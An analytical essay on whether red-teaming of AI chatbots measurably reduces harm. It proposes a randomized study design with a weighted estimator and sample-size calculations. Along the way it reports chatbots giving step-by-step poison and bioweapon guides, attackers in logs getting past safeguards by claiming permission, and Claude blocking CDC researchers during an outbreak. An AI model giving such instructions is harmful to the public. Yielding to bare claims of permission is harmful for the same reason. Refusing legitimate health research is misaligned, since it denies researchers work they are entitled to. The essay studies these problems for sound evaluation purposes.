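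The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about making poisons or biological weapons since summer 2025. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. Employees also kept finding problem replies after GPT-5's release. The reporting shows that this kind of failure occurs in real use, but not that anyone carried out an attack with the help.

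Refusing more often would also carry risk. OpenAI executives reportedly told staff that models should not refuse so often that they block health researchers. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Incident databases are an unreliable way to check whether harm falls after a fix, because they depend on what people report. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, concerns instructions that chatbots gave, not an attack. A newspaper investigation can lead to more entries even if the number of people harmed stays the same or falls.

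### The dispute over red-teaming's practical worth

Red-teaming can be justified in practice without measuring its effect, because a developer can fix a fault before release only if someone has found it. When the fix works, the harm does not occur and so cannot be counted. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products, calls social harms from AI pervasive but difficult to measure. It also distinguishes red-teaming from safety benchmarking, which implies that a red team can be useful without producing a failure rate.

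Some evidence suggests that companies act on what testers find. In October 2024, GAO reported that, according to developers, evaluations may lead them to delay a release or correct a model. In SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), the microbiologist David Relman recalls that a chatbot described how to make a pathogen resist treatment. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such replies contain public information and do not enable real harm. If they are right, even a fix that worked would prevent little harm of this kind.

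Anthropic also says it blocked efforts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). That makes it more plausible that safeguards prevent harm, but it doesn't show what the people did after being blocked, or whether red-teaming had led to the safeguards that stopped them.

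Critics worry that red-teaming may mainly make people feel safer. Feffer and Sinha wrote in 2024 that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", though they also thought companies might use it effectively in private. Red-teaming can ease the fears of the public, governments and investors, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*. A US executive order from October 2023, no longer in force, required developers of certain high-risk models to share their red-team results. Red-teaming could even increase harm if such results lead a government to allow a product it would otherwise have stopped, or a company to release one early.

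*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) discusses the concern that red-teaming may be more performative than effective. It recommends more attention to real attacks, which are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. In the Talos logs, many of the successful attackers simply claimed to have permission, which supports that advice. A red team that concentrated on ingenious jailbreaks might find impressive failures but miss the requests that criminals were making.

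How much reassurance a good test result gives depends partly on how common the harm is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that one result can change a reasonable person's belief for a given number of tests. Suppose 1,000 independent tests produce no failures. That result is about 23,000 times as likely if the failure rate is zero as if it is 1%. But it is only 1.001 times as likely if the rate is zero as if it is one in a million, so the tests provide almost no evidence about which of those two rates is correct.

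Kaur applied this reasoning to eight sets of tests and concluded that they were adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The limit also applies to adaptive red-teaming. Even an attack with a high success rate can't help anyone tell safe models from unsafe ones if it succeeds equally often on both.

Prevented harm can be detected across a large group, even though it leaves no record in a single case. A vaccine trial can show fewer infections among vaccinated people without identifying who would otherwise have been infected. Developers could compare groups of users in a similar way.

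### A study that could measure the effect

*Reality Check* (2025) suggests combining red-teaming with field testing to find out whether the faults also appear in regular use. A developer with a large chat service could also compare single-turn and multi-turn red-teaming. Two red teams with equal budgets would test the same model, one sending only single messages and the other holding conversations. The developer would use the same training method to build a fix from each team's findings, then randomly assign accounts to four groups: no new fix, the single-turn fix, the multi-turn fix, or both.

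Assigning accounts rather than conversations to versions would keep each user on the same version in every chat. After about six weeks, everyone would get the version that had worked best. Developers already release many changes gradually, so this delay need not be unusual. Withholding the fix for a severe failure would be hard to justify, so those fixes should go to everyone at once and stay outside the study.

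Reviewers would then read a sample of conversations without knowing which version of the model had taken part. A purely random sample would contain very few dangerous conversations, so the developer would select more of those that a detector had flagged and correct for this afterwards:

rate = (1/N) · Σ y_i / π_i

Here N is the number of conversations in the group, π_i is the chance of selecting conversation i, and y_i is 1 if the reviewers find a harmful reply in it and 0 otherwise. If the study selects one in ten flagged conversations and one in 10,000 unflagged ones, a harmful flagged conversation counts as 10 and a harmful unflagged one as 10,000. Including unflagged conversations makes the estimate less precise, but without them the estimate would leave out any harmful conversations the detector misses.

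Testing whether a fix reduces harm in real use requires a large sample, but a major service could supply one. Suppose 10% of conversations with signs of suicidal planning contain a harmful reply, and a fix lowers this to 7%. By the standard formula, a study would need about 1,350 such conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users have such a conversation in a given week, so each group would need roughly 900,000 users for one week. Distinguishing this fix from one that lowers the rate to 6% would require about 9,500 conversations per group, or more than six million users.

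Disagreement between reviewers would raise the number of conversations needed. If two clinicians agree 74% of the time and make independent errors at the same rate, each is wrong about 15% of the time. With one reviewer per conversation, the first comparison would then need about 6,100 conversations in each group instead of 1,350. Having several reviewers judge each conversation would lower that number but cost more. Reviewers would be reading some of the most private messages people write, so the developer would have to remove names and limit access.

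The study should also count harmless requests that the model refuses, and follow accounts after a refusal to see whether the user gets the same help in a later message or chat. It would be harder to observe whether users turn to other companies' chatbots, but some might agree to share that information. To measure harm itself, the researchers could survey volunteers in each group about their health or, with permission, consult their medical records. Serious outcomes would be much rarer than harmful replies, so measuring them might require far more people or a much longer study.

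The design suits harm to vulnerable users better than deliberate misuse. An attacker with several accounts could look for one without the fix, which would make the fix seem less effective than it would be if everyone had it. For catastrophic attacks, the developer could not wait for enough harm to compare the groups. It could instead give volunteers a safe task that requires similar skills, with one group using only web search, a second using the original model and a third using the repaired model. The difference between the first two groups would show how much the original model helps, and the third group's results would show how much of that help the fix removes.
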